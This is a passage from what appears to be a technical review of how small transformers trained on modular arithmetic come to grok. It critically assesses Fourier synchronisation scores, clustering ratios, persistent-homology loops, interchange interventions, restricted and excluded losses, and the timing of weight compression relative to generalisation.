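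Swaroop then kept only each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases, and replaced the learned weights with ideal waves. Average accuracy rose from 0.40% to 95.8%. The same procedure recovered substantial accuracy from networks saved when they first reached 99% training accuracy, long before they generalised. These results show that the frequencies and phases can be nearly right in a network whose answers to unseen pairs are nearly all wrong. But the replacement also removes noise and gives every neuron the same strength, so the recovered accuracy doesn't mean that a working Fourier solution was already producing the networks' answers.

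### Why the order of the numbers matters

A Fourier measure can also miss structure, because a frequency is defined only relative to an ordering of the inputs. Sivasankar tested how much this matters in 60 two-layer transformers trained on multiplication, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113.

The test used the synchronisation score. For each neuron in the first MLP block, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer and found the strongest frequency in the resulting list of values. If S is the largest share of neurons with the same strongest frequency, the score is

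(S − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the share expected by chance, one divided by the number of frequencies. With 48 frequencies, a score of 0.5 means that about 51% of the neurons agree.

For addition, the right order for seeing Fourier structure is numerical. For multiplication, it is the order of the numbers' discrete logarithms, the exponents that produce each number from a fixed base. Modulo 11, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6. Multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list, counting from zero. For example, 4 is at position 2 and 8 is at position 3, and their product, 32, leaves the remainder 10, which is at position 5.

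Suppose that two neurons have activations that go through one full wave over this list, with B a quarter of a turn out of phase with A. Their power is distributed as follows:

| Frequency | A and B, discrete-log order | A, numerical order | B, numerical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 26% | 4% |
| 2 | 0% | 38% | 8% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 58% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 2% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 29% |

In discrete-log order, the two neurons match perfectly. In numerical order, the strongest frequency is 2 for A and 3 for B, so they score as a mismatch, although their activations have not changed.

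Sivasankar found the same effect in trained networks. In all 60, the score reached 0.5 earlier in discrete-log order than in numerical order or random orders. When the score also had to stay above 0.5 for 500 steps, discrete-log order came first in 59. The choice of order could also change whether structure seemed to appear before or after generalisation. At p = 97, the score reached 0.5 before the grokking onset in all 20 networks in discrete-log order, but in only three in numerical order and in none in random orders.

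Discrete-log order also came first in most networks under the equal-rise correction described earlier, which adjusts for that order's higher scores before training. This held for every required rise Sivasankar tried, from 0.10 to 0.35.

Under the stricter rule, synchronisation preceded generalisation by an average of 1,960 steps at p = 59, 1,237 at p = 97 and 405 at p = 113. At p = 113, seven of the 20 networks synchronised only at or after the onset of generalisation. Sivasankar has no explanation for the difference between primes.

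Sivasankar also trained networks on the composition tables of six finite groups, which each have their own counterparts to frequencies. For each group, in all or all but one of the networks, structure crossed the fixed threshold in the group's own terms before it did in random orders. With equal rises, the result held in every comparison for four groups and in seven of ten for a fifth. It failed completely for the sixth, D16, the group of 32 rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon.

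Part of the reason is that D16 networks put about half of their power (49%, against 15% in untrained networks) into patterns that take only two opposite values, such as one value for every rotation and its negative for every reflection. The synchronisation score excludes these patterns. They have no phase, so neurons that share one have the same activations apart from scale, and they agree however a researcher orders the answers. Random orders could therefore reveal much of the structure in D16 networks as early as the group's own terms did. Late in training, most neurons in the networks for all six groups had nearly the same pattern, so the layer looked organised in any order. The order therefore affects when structure becomes visible more than whether it does.

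### What a lead over grokking is worth

The first version of Sivasankar's paper, *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, made much stronger claims. It reported that synchronisation came 500 to 3,000 steps before the onset in nine runs on modular addition, and 1,722 steps before it on average. It called the score the earliest available predictor of the Fourier solution, and it called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking. Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim had changed only weight decay.

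The first version's significance test shuffled the strongest frequencies among the neurons. This was a flaw because shuffling doesn't change how many neurons share each frequency, so every shuffle gave the same score. The revised paper uses untrained networks for comparison instead.

The first version's multiplication analysis averaged activations over inputs with the same sum, although the network was computing products. It placed synchronisation 10,000 steps after generalisation, and Sivasankar concluded that the early signal was specific to addition. The discrete-log comparison replaces that result. Sivasankar has not re-examined the addition runs and no longer relies on them. A reader had also found inconsistencies in the first version, such as tables that gave different synchronisation steps for the same run. The average lead of 1,722 steps should therefore not count as evidence.

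Even if synchronisation reliably comes before generalisation, that is weak evidence, because memorisation does too. All 179 networks that generalised in the revised study had memorised their training data first, and in every task memorisation preceded the onset of generalisation by longer, on average, than synchronisation did. On the table of permutations of five objects, ten of 20 networks synchronised before they finished memorising.

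The synchronisation step is also a poor predictor of when a network will generalise. The rank correlation across the nine tasks was weak, at 0.18, and the gap between synchronisation and the onset of generalisation often varied more than the onset did. On multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation across seeds was 549 steps for the onset and 1,110 for the gap. Adding the average gap to a network's synchronisation step would therefore predict its onset less accurately than always guessing the average onset.

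It is also unclear how much the measured layer contributes to the answer. In one addition run from the earlier work, removing the first MLP block lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any of the other three main components lowered it by at least 88 points. Sivasankar accepts that the structure in this layer may accompany the main computation rather than carry it out.

The comparison between orders avoids these weaknesses because it uses the same activations from the same network for every order. It gives good evidence that the right order reveals structure earlier, but not that this structure causes generalisation.

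### Clusters of inputs with the same answer

A different approach ignores waves and measures whether inputs with the same answer have similar representations. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, used the ratio

mean squared distance between class centres / mean squared distance of inputs from their own class centre

where a class is all the inputs with one answer and its centre is the average of their representations. Golwala computed this ratio in the last layer before the logits, on up to 1,500 held-out inputs.

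In eight one-layer transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97, the ratio rose to 2.5 times its step-3,000 level before test accuracy reached 95%. It reached that level between steps 4,200 and 5,900, which was 500 to 1,300 steps before accuracy reached 95%, with an average lead of 950. Howe found a similar order in another experiment, where clustering or Fourier concentration passed a low threshold before accuracy reached 95% in all 51 generalising runs.

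Golwala's inputs are held out, so memorising the training pairs can't directly raise the ratio. But this also makes the ratio close to a measure of generalisation, because once unseen inputs form a separate cluster for each answer, the output layer only has to match the clusters to the answers.

Much of the lead may also come from comparing an early stage of clustering with a late stage of generalisation. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the ratio crossed its threshold. By then, accuracy had reached 32 to 37% in three runs, 99% in a fourth and 7% in the fifth. Clustering and accuracy were therefore rising at nearly the same time in most of these runs.

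Golwala also varied the share of the data used for training, with one run per setting. The ratio led the onset by 3,400 steps with 20% of the data and by 500 steps with 30%. It lagged by 500 steps with 40%, and the two came at the same recorded step with 50%. Golwala concludes that clustering and generalisation happen almost together when data is plentiful. However, Golwala measured the baseline at step 3,000, exactly when the run with 40% reached its onset and only 100 steps before the run with 50% did. Much of the clustering had probably happened by then, so these two runs can't show whether clustering or generalisation came first.

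The longest lead came on the table of permutations of five objects, where the ratio crossed its threshold at step 5,400 and the onset was at step 20,200. In that run the overall size of the weights also crossed its threshold early, 12,600 steps before the onset, although in almost all the other runs it crossed after the onset. A general change early in training could therefore explain part of the ratio's lead.

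In three further runs, Golwala changed the training settings at the moment the ratio crossed its threshold. Reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 moved the average onset from step 5,567 to step 16,267. Cutting the learning rate tenfold stopped two of three networks from generalising within 20,000 steps. Golwala reads this as suggestive evidence that the ratio tracks a condition behind generalisation. But the experiment changed weight decay and the learning rate, not the clustering, which is the same flaw as in the experiment Sivasankar withdrew. It shows that crossing the threshold isn't enough for a network to generalise soon afterwards.

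### Loops in the embedding

Numbers arranged around a circle form a loop, which researchers can detect with persistent homology without knowing the loop's frequency or the order of the numbers. This method joins every pair of points closer than a chosen distance, fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined, and tracks the resulting shape as the distance grows. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a ring when the distance reaches 0.87, and the ring fills in at 1.95. The difference, 1.08, is the loop's persistence. Loops that arise by chance in scattered points usually fill in soon after they form.

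In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the embeddings of two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, with five random seeds per setting. At p = 197, the persistence of the longest-lived loop stayed near 0.08 during the plateau and rose to 0.20–0.25 as the networks generalised. The networks generalised around steps 15,000 to 20,000 when trained on 30% of the data and around steps 35,000 to 45,000 when trained on 20%, and the loop also appeared later with 20%. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* also reports that the main loop's persistence rises sharply at the transition, to well above the level in random sets of points.

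Tang and colleagues' controls support a link between the change in the embedding and generalisation, unlike Mehendale and Chopra's test of the IPR. When they shuffled up to 10% of the training labels, the transformers still grokked and the loop formed. When they shuffled 20% or more, the networks memorised but did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the change in the embedding faded.

Tang and colleagues then compared when test accuracy and the embedding changed. In the transformers, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the embedding did. They suggest that a transformer first learns a working map from inputs to answers and only later reorganises its representations into a more compact and coherent shape. In networks with three hidden layers and no attention, both changed at about the same time.

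The lag in the transformers is less certain than the rise itself. Tang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the lag is only two checkpoints long. They also plot the lag for a different quantity, the sum of the distances at which separate points join into one cluster. That lag shows that the points drew together after accuracy began to change, which is only indirect evidence that the loop appeared late.

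A loop could also become visible late even if the waves that produce it formed early. A network that uses several frequencies puts the numbers on several circles at once, and noise in other directions can hide the overall loop. Tang and colleagues say that the loop becomes apparent only after the representations have contracted into fewer dimensions. In a run they examined in detail, the embedding's power gradually became concentrated in a few frequencies during training.

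Some summaries of the loops fall during grokking. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) added up the persistence of all loops among the representations of 300 test inputs, in 12 runs on modular addition and multiplication. The total fell across the transition in ten runs and rose slightly in the other two. A total can fall while the main loop grows if many small loops disappear. Tang and colleagues saw this in the third hidden layer of some of their networks without attention. The raw total also depends on scale, so it falls if all the representations shrink.

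From such differences, Truong (2026) concludes in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that whether a change comes before or after grokking depends on the measure. Truong's example of an early change is the addition result from Sivasankar's first version. That result can no longer support the point, but the multiplication networks at p = 59 and p = 97 do. The separate studies still can't establish a sequence within one network. Sivasankar measured activations in the first MLP block during multiplication, whereas Tang and colleagues measured embeddings during addition and used a learning rate three times as high.

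## Causal control of network components, and when it appears

To test for causal control, researchers change one component of a saved network and check whether the output changes as a theory of the network predicts. This test is needed because a network can contain waves or loops that it doesn't use to produce its answers.

When causal control appears depends heavily on how researchers score it, because a score that counts correct answers on unseen pairs can't rise until the network generalises. Nanda and colleagues used training pairs instead, and their score rose throughout most of the plateau.

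### Four ways to intervene

| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes the component, and performance falls | The network needs the component (necessity) |
| Keep-only test | Removes everything else, and performance survives | The component is enough to produce the answers (sufficiency) |
| Interchange intervention | Copies the component's activation from another input's run, and the answer changes as predicted | The component carries the value that the theory assigns to it |
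| Steering | Sets the component to a value chosen to produce a particular answer, and that answer appears | The rest of the network reads the component as the theory describes |

Nanda and colleagues ran ablations on their network after training. According to their theory, the map from the 512 neurons to the logits uses only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Removing those directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. They also replaced the activations of 433 neurons with the theory's formula for them, which raised the loss by only 3%.

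Ablation can disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with the component's normal function. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3. A network that only lacked information about its inputs could keep its loss at 4.73 by giving every answer equal probability, so the ablated network was giving very confident wrong answers.

Ablations and keep-only tests also don't identify what a component represents. A network that has memorised its training pairs needs its representation of the number 3 just as much as a network that adds. Interchange interventions are more specific. Suppose that a network has learned addition modulo 97:

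1. Run it on the base pair (3, 5), which gives 8.
2. Run it on a source pair that begins with 40, such as (40, 22), and save its representation of 40.
3. Run it on (3, 5) again, but replace its representation of 3 with the saved representation of 40.

If the component carries the first number and the network adds, the output should now be 45. The base answer is 8 and the source answer is 62, so the network can produce 45 only by combining information from both runs.

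Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. Chance accuracy is about 1% with 97 possible answers and 50% for a quantity that is either 0 or 1.

### A coincidence built into the score

In the example above, interchange accuracy can't rise before the network generalises. The swap replaces the whole representation of 3, so the rest of the computation is the same as if the input had been (40, 5). If the network never trained on (40, 5) and has only memorised its training pairs, it can't output 45 except by luck, however well organised its components are.

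If 30% of all pairs are training pairs, about 30% of random swaps lead to one of them, and so

interchange accuracy = 0.3 × training accuracy + 0.7 × test accuracy

With training accuracy at 100%, the score is 31% when test accuracy is 1%, 65% when it is 50% and 96.5% when it is 95%. The score is then only test accuracy on a different scale, so a graph of it would show causal control appearing exactly when the network generalises. Because this coincidence is built into the measures, it can't support the claim that the two emerge together.

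The link is weaker if researchers swap only part of a representation, or swap it deeper in the network, because the output can then differ from the network's ordinary answer to (40, 5). But the swap still counts as a success only if the network outputs the right answer for a combination it may never have trained on. During the plateau, noise from the memorising part can outweigh a working but weak Fourier part. The swap then counts as a failure in interchange accuracy, even if it changed the Fourier part exactly as predicted.

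### Scores that can rise earlier

One remedy is to separately score the swaps that lead to training pairs, because the network answers those pairs correctly throughout the plateau. Each swap must then replace only part of a number's representation, because a memorising network would also pass if the whole representation were swapped. For example, a researcher could replace only the waves at the key frequencies in the representation of 3. A network that recognises 3 by its other features would still answer 8, while one that relies on the Fourier solution would move towards 45.

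Researchers can also measure the effect on the logits instead of counting answers. Suppose the logit for 45 is 6 below the logit for 8 before the swap and 2 below it afterwards. The network still answers 8, so the swap counts as a failure in interchange accuracy, but it has moved the difference by 4 in the predicted direction. Averaging over many swaps can reveal a small but consistent effect even when noise determines the individual answers.

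Another option is to divide interchange accuracy by the network's ordinary accuracy on the pairs the swaps produce. When the swap replaces an entire number, this ratio is always 1, which correctly shows that interchange accuracy gives no information beyond ordinary accuracy. The ratio is unreliable for unseen pairs early in the plateau, because dividing by an accuracy near 1% magnifies the noise.

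Many methods search for whichever component gives the highest score, and a flexible enough search may find a high-scoring one by chance. Comparisons with untrained networks and with wrong hypotheses (for instance, that the network subtracts, so that the swap should give 35) detect this, but they don't remove the coincidence with test accuracy.

Some steering tests are too easy, because any accurate network passes them. In *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division*, Yudin trained two-layer transformers on division and changed the activation vector just before the output layer. Replacing it with the average vector for a target answer produced that answer every time, for all 96 targets in all five seeds. Yudin argues that the replacement would have failed if the geometry were only noise. However, the output layer is a linear map, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect which logit is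 highest. If every vector in the average gives the target the highest logit, the average must do so too. A network that had only memorised its training pairs would therefore pass if the averages came from those pairs.

Yudin's rotation test is more informative. It rotates the vector around the Fourier circles by the angle that should move the answer a chosen number of places in discrete-log order. This gave the predicted answer 96.7% of the time, for shifts of up to 48 places in either direction. Adding the straight-line difference between two answers' vectors, a standard way to steer language models, worked only about 50% of the time and became much less reliable beyond four or five places. A straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle, so this method produces vectors that the network never produces itself. A memorising network can be accurate without arranging its answers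 on circles, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that rotation will work. Yudin rotated the vectors only in trained networks, so the result doesn't show when this control appears during training.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues computed two losses throughout training. Excluded loss is a version of ablation, and restricted loss is a version of the keep-only test. At each checkpoint, they split the logits for all 12,769 pairs (a, b) into waves in a and b.

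The excluded loss on the training pairs, which leaves out the key frequencies, measured how much the network's correct answers on those pairs depended on those frequencies.

The restricted loss is computed from logits that keep only a constant and the terms that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies. Its definition doesn't limit it to training or unseen pairs, but the choice of pairs should matter little. The terms depend only on a + b, so pairs with the same sum get the same restricted logits whether or not the network trained on them.

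The two losses, together with the test loss, divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, because the memorised answers hardly depend on the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises, because the network still gets its training pairs right but relies increasingly on the key frequencies to do so. The weights shrink slowly during this phase and sharply during cleanup, when Nanda and colleagues say weight decay removes what is left of the memorising part. Four other seeds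 went through the same phases, although the timing of the two later phases differed.

Excluded loss starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops, which is strong evidence that the network starts to depend on the key frequencies well before it generalises. The score is continuous and uses pairs on which accuracy is already 100%, so its definition does not tie it to test accuracy. The early rise counts against the claim that causal control and generalisation arrive at the same step. Because the rise is smooth, it is also hard to date causal control to any particular step.

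The main caveat is that Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies from the finished network, by finding which ones had substantial coefficients in the map from neurons to logits. Nobody could therefore have used the score to predict grokking, although this choice doesn't explain why the score rises during the plateau rather than at the end. To avoid the problem, they suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and taking the largest, and they report that the resulting curves look broadly similar.

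Another limitation is that both losses are computed by editing the logits rather than a component inside the network, so they show what form the network's output takes but not which neurons or heads produce it. The ten-direction test described earlier does intervene on the neurons, but only in the fully trained network.

The excluded loss could also rise before the network has a working rule. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the neurons already tended towards single frequencies when the network got only its training pairs and their mirror images right, so removing those frequencies could well have made the training answers worse. The restricted loss helps here because it measures whether the key frequencies can produce the right answers on their own, and it too starts to improve during the plateau.

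Accuracy on the restricted logits, which Nanda and colleagues also plot, is easier to misread. They take it to show that the network can generalise before it removes the noise. But keeping only waves in a + b averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum, about 30% of which are training pairs. For example, a pure lookup table could add 20 to the correct logit on training pairs and output only zeros on unseen ones. After averaging, the correct answer would lead by about 6 on every pair, including the unseen ones. Keeping only five frequencies would shrink this lead, but the correct answer would still come first. The lookup table would therefore score 100% without containing any rule.

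The restricted loss is much less likely to be misleading in this way. It would be about 4.2 for the same lookup table, not far below the 4.73 for uniform guessing, but it was 0.00000007 for the finished network.

### Interventions at successive checkpoints

In *From Groups to Rings*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used interchange accuracy to determine when causal control appears, and they report that it appears together with generalisation. They studied 11 small number systems built on arithmetic modulo 2, 3, 5 or 7. Such systems can often be split into parts that don't interact. For example, if the elements are pairs of numbers modulo 5 and each part is multiplied separately, then (2, 3) × (4, 2) = (3, 1). If a network computes the parts separately, swapping its representation of the first part should change only the first part of its answer.

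All the grokked networks had an interchange accuracy of at least 97%. This includes networks trained on six systems that can't be split completely into simple parts, because they contain nonzero elements that become zero when raised to some power. Zheng and colleagues also report that the networks' alignment with the parts emerged "synchronously with grokking".

The scores are good evidence about the finished networks, but much weaker evidence about when the parts became separate. Raw interchange accuracy counts correct answers, so on unseen inputs it has to rise with test accuracy. It would look much the same whether the network separated the parts when it generalised or much earlier, while it was still getting the answers wrong.

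Another of their findings suggests a way to tell these cases apart. The networks' mistakes were confined to individual parts 3.8 times as often as chance would predict, which Zheng and colleagues take to show that the separation isn't just a by-product of accuracy. The measure requires only wrong answers, and a network in the plateau produces plenty of those on unseen inputs. Applying it at successive checkpoints could show whether the parts separate before the network generalises.

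*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) relies on ablation and keep-only tests instead. Its method comes from control theory, where engineers simplify a system by keeping only the parts of its internal state that the inputs can influence and that can be inferred from the outputs. In three transformers trained on addition modulo 53, this method found small subspaces that formed as test accuracy rose and were necessary and sufficient after grokking. If sufficiency means matching good performance on unseen pairs, it has the same limitation as interchange accuracy, because there is no such performance to match before grokking.

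*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* avoids part of the problem by using a graded score. The researchers copied an attention head's output from one run to another and measured how much this changed the gap between the correct answer's logit and an alternative's. The main network had 48 layers and was trained on half the pairs modulo 97. Over 1,000 random problems, restoring the most important heads consistently shifted the logit gap in favour of the correct answer, while random patches had effects centred on zero. About 40 of the 48 layers contributed almost nothing, and the scores of the top five heads varied little across five seeds.

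But random problems include both training pairs and unseen ones. A memorising network also has heads that carry information about the correct answer to a training pair, so a positive score shows that a head matters but not that it applies a general rule. It is also unclear when the scores were measured, because the paper describes them as coming from fully trained networks but reports them for four stages of training.

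*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning* also isolates a "rule component" by averaging over inputs that share an answer, and reports that this component generalises long before the full network does. If the averages include training pairs, this result has the same weakness as restricted accuracy, because a lookup table would also pass this test.

### Binary increment

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, have the most detailed record of interchange accuracy during grokking. Their task was to add 1 to a binary number, so that 0111 becomes 1000. A known algorithm does this with three quantities for each position:

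- the input bit
- the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to the right are 1
- the output bit, which is the input bit flipped if the carry is 1 and unchanged otherwise

The researchers trained two-layer transformers on half of all 16-bit numbers. For each quantity, they then used gradient descent to search for a single direction in the network's activations that could be swapped between inputs with the predicted effect. They ran the search on 2,000 pairs of inputs for each position and scored the result on 1,000 other pairs.

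In the finished networks, interchange accuracy was 98% for the input bit, 96% for the carry and 97% for the output bit. Three controls indicate that the search could not fit just any hypothesis. In an untrained network, all three scores were about 50%. When Lu and colleagues replaced the rule for the output bit with a wrong one, its score fell to 52% or 54%, depending on the rule. When they applied the original hypothesis to networks that had learned to subtract 1, the input bit, which both tasks use, scored 97%, but the carry scored 54% and the output bit 52%.

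The networks memorised the training data by about step 1,800 and got 99% of unseen numbers right at about step 18,600. By step 12,500, the lowest of the three scores had risen only from 50% to about 56%. The scores then rose quickly, with the input bit's rise centred on step 14,500, the carry's on step 16,000 and the output bit's on step 17,200. All three were above 95% by step 18,600. Test accuracy rose over the same period. Lu and colleagues conclude that the change "coincides precisely with the onset of generalization".

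Lu and colleagues didn't separate swaps that led to training numbers from swaps that led to unseen ones, so some of the coincidence could be an artefact of the test, but not all of it. Swapping one input bit turns the base number into another number, and half of all numbers were in the training data. A memorising network that kept the input bit in one direction and looked up its answers from there could get the swaps that led to training numbers right and guess correctly on half of the others, for a score of about 75%. The input bit's score peaked at about 58% during the plateau, so the memorising networks don't seem to have kept the input bit in a usable direction, at least not where they looked.

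They used the finished network to choose which layer to examine for each quantity. They checked that this layer remained the best one at every checkpoint after grokking, but they could have missed a quantity that was elsewhere in the network during the plateau.

The claim of a precise coincidence also depends on how they scored the two changes. Test accuracy counts a number as correct only if all 16 bits are right, but interchange accuracy scores one bit at a time. If errors were independent, a network with 95% of bits right would get only 44% of numbers right. Accuracy on single bits could therefore have risen noticeably earlier than the reported test accuracy. The lowest interchange score settled at 95.5%, so a 95% threshold dates causal control to the very end of its rise. The midpoints of that rise come 1,400 to 4,100 steps before the grokking step, although that step is also near the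 end of the rise in test accuracy.

The carry scores have another weakness at the left-hand positions. At the leading bit of a 16-bit number, the carry is 1 for only two of the 65,536 inputs, those in which the other 15 bits are all 1. Every swap between different carries at that position therefore involves one of those two inputs, both when searching for the direction and when scoring it. A direction that only distinguished those two inputs from the rest could score well there.

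### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

A swap along one direction can have the predicted effect even if the network never uses that direction to carry the quantity. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a network's state consists of three numbers, (x, 0, x), where x is either 1 or −1. The output is three times the second number plus the third. The first number equals x but has no effect on the output. Changing the second number would strongly affect the output, but it is always 0. The output depends on x only through the third number.

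If the base state has x = −1 and the source state has x = 1, swapping along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally changes the base state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1) and the output from −1 to 2. The output's sign flips, as predicted, and the same happens in reverse. Interchange accuracy is therefore 100%, even though the direction doesn't include the third number. The swap uses the information in the first number to activate the second, which normally does nothing.

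Swapping the two parts of the direction separately can expose this. Neither swap has any effect, because nothing uses the first number and the second number is 0 in both states.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. They showed that some explanations researchers would accept also count as illusions under this definition, so the test can reject correct explanations. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches. The reply weakens the case for treating every direction that fails the test as false, but a search could still find a direction like the one in the example.

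Lu and colleagues cite the illusion as a weakness of older patching methods, but their own search looks for directions in the same way and is open to the same objection. They answer a related objection by comparing their directions with those of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the activations. The probes identified the three quantities with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the probes' directions gave an interchange accuracy of only 68 to 82%. Lu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that their search finds causal structure rather than just information. However, an illusion would produce a gap too. In the example, a probe could predict x perfectly from the first number, even though swapping that number would do nothing.

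Their comparison with sparse autoencoders is better evidence. These networks learn to reconstruct activations from a small number of directions, and their training doesn't specify which quantities to find. The closest autoencoder directions had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.91 with the directions from the search, where 1 means identical. An autoencoder learns from how activations vary, so nothing in its training favours a direction that never varies. A half-dormant direction, like the one in the example, could therefore have a similarity of at most 0.71. The results make an even mixture unlikely, although a smaller dormant part could remain.

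Illusions also cast more doubt on the high scores after grokking than on the low ones before it, because they make a component look more important than it is. They can't explain the low scores during the plateau, when the search was equally free to find misleading directions.

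## Whether compression comes before or after generalisation

The Fourier solution needs only two directions per frequency, so a network that uses four frequencies could solve the task with eight of its 128 directions. A network that has memorised thousands of pairs one by one is likely to need many more. Researchers therefore expect weights and representations to compress, or come to use fewer directions, during grokking. Most studies find that they do, but disagree about when, with published estimates ranging from more than 200,000 steps before generalisation to more than 10,000 steps after it.

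The order matters because compression can only be what makes a network generalise if it comes first.

### Counting directions

The most common count is the effective rank of a matrix:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Four equal singular values each have a share of 0.25, and the formula gives exactly 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.56, because one direction dominates but the other three still count for something.

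Variants of the formula give different numbers for the same matrix. Some researchers square the singular values before computing the shares, which lowers the value for the second example from 2.56 to 1.33. The participation ratio, (Σμ)²/Σμ², where each μ is a squared singular value, gives 1.12 for the same example.

Effective rank describes only the matrix itself, so Mehendale and Chopra also measured how many of its directions the network needs. They kept only the k strongest singular directions of one weight matrix and left the rest of the network unchanged. The accuracy count is the smallest k that keeps 99% of the test accuracy. The output count is the smallest k that keeps the network's outputs within 10% of their original values, measured over all test inputs together.

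As the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer grows, the accuracy count can fall even when the outputs depend on as many directions as before. Suppose that the right answer scores 1.1 and the best wrong answer 1.0, and that removing a certain direction lowers the right answer by 0.15 and raises the wrong one by 0.15. The wrong answer then scores higher, so the accuracy count includes that direction. Later in training, the two scores are 1.5 and 0.5. Removing the direction changes them by the same amounts, to 1.35 and 0.65, but the right answer still scores higher, so the accuracy count no longer includes the direction. The output count includes it both times, because the outputs change by about 14% in the first case and 13% in the second.

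### Compression in transformers that grok

Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of W_in, the matrix that feeds the MLP neurons, in the 29 transformers that grokked. The effective rank fell in two stages, and the first was unrelated to grokking. The random initial weights spread over all directions, and weight decay shrank them to 2% of their original size by step 4,000. This alone brought the effective rank down to about 60% of its starting value. A sharper fall came around the time each network generalised. Its steepest point came 905 steps after the grokking onset on average, and came after the onset in 27 of the 29 networks.

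Compression followed generalisation rather than memorisation. These runs can distinguish the two because every network memorised its training data almost at once, while the onset of generalisation varied by a factor of about three. Across seeds, the step of steepest compression correlated with the onset at 0.99, and the gap between them had a standard deviation of only about 500 steps. Sivasankar's synchronisation score tracked the onset far less closely. The result also held in 15 networks that Mehendale and Chopra trained only after settling on their measure, with an average gap of 850 steps.

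Networks that never generalised compressed much less. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in the seven that only memorised. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, which could account for part of the difference, but the seventh had the standard weight decay, and its effective rank fell by 15%.

Mehendale and Chopra also compared networks at the same training step, to rule out the possibility that those that grokked early were simply further along in a general decline. They counted the directions that held 99% of the sum of W_in's squared singular values. At step 12,500, the average was 32 in the 20 networks that had already grokked and 72 in the nine that had not yet grokked. The count was 86 in the network with standard weight decay that never grokked.

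The second fall began before its steepest point, about 1,890 steps ahead of the onset, and was 37% complete by the onset. When the fall began, test accuracy averaged 34% and had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. Compression therefore overlaps with the rise in test accuracy but starts too late to trigger it.

### Three changes in the same runs

Mehendale and Chopra saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and computed the output counts and the restricted and excluded losses at each one. They measured performance, geometry and the network's dependence on its key frequencies in the same 29 runs, so their study is the closest available test of whether the three emerge together.

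| Change | Half-way point, relative to the grokking onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss falls | 1,966 steps before |
| Test accuracy reaches 50% | about 1,060 steps before |
| Excluded loss rises | 1,026 steps before |
| Output count of W_out falls | 957 steps before |
| Output count of W_in falls | 862 steps before |
| Output count of W_U falls | 741 steps before |
| Output count of W_E falls | 26 steps after |

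The date for test accuracy follows from two other averages in the paper's results. The output counts fell from 27–53 directions needed per matrix 3,000 steps before the onset to 11–17 at the onset and 9–14 another 3,000 steps later.

Test accuracy, the excluded loss and three of the four output counts reached the half-way points of their changes within about 320 steps of one another, little more than the spacing between checkpoints. This is the best evidence so far that performance, geometry and dependence on the key frequencies change together.

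The restricted loss and the embedding, W_E, don't fit that pattern. The restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 900 steps before test accuracy reached 50%, so the key frequencies could produce good answers on their own before the network's full output did. W_E was only halfway through narrowing at the onset.

The half-way points probably also make the changes look closer together than they were. Mehendale and Chopra computed the half-way points for the losses and output counts over a window starting 3,000 steps before the onset. By then the restricted loss already averaged 2.09, less than half of the 4.57 from giving all 97 answers equal probability, and the excluded loss had climbed to 4.8. Measured over the whole of training, both half-way points would come earlier than the table shows.

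Their version of the restricted loss is also slightly easier to lower than the original, because it keeps the key-frequency waves across the candidate answers and uses training pairs. A pure lookup table that raised the right answer's score by 12 on each of those pairs would get a restricted loss of about 3.4. Memorisation could therefore explain some of the early improvement, but it could not plausibly explain the fall to about 0.1 by the onset.

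The output count is obtained by intervention: directions are deleted and the effect is measured. It measures how many directions the outputs depend on, but not whether those directions carry what the Fourier account predicts. Mehendale and Chopra link the compression to the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described, in which the network loses its memorising part. If they are right, compression happens more because the memorised solution disappears than because the general one forms, which would explain why the restricted loss improves first.

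### A network that generalises without narrowing

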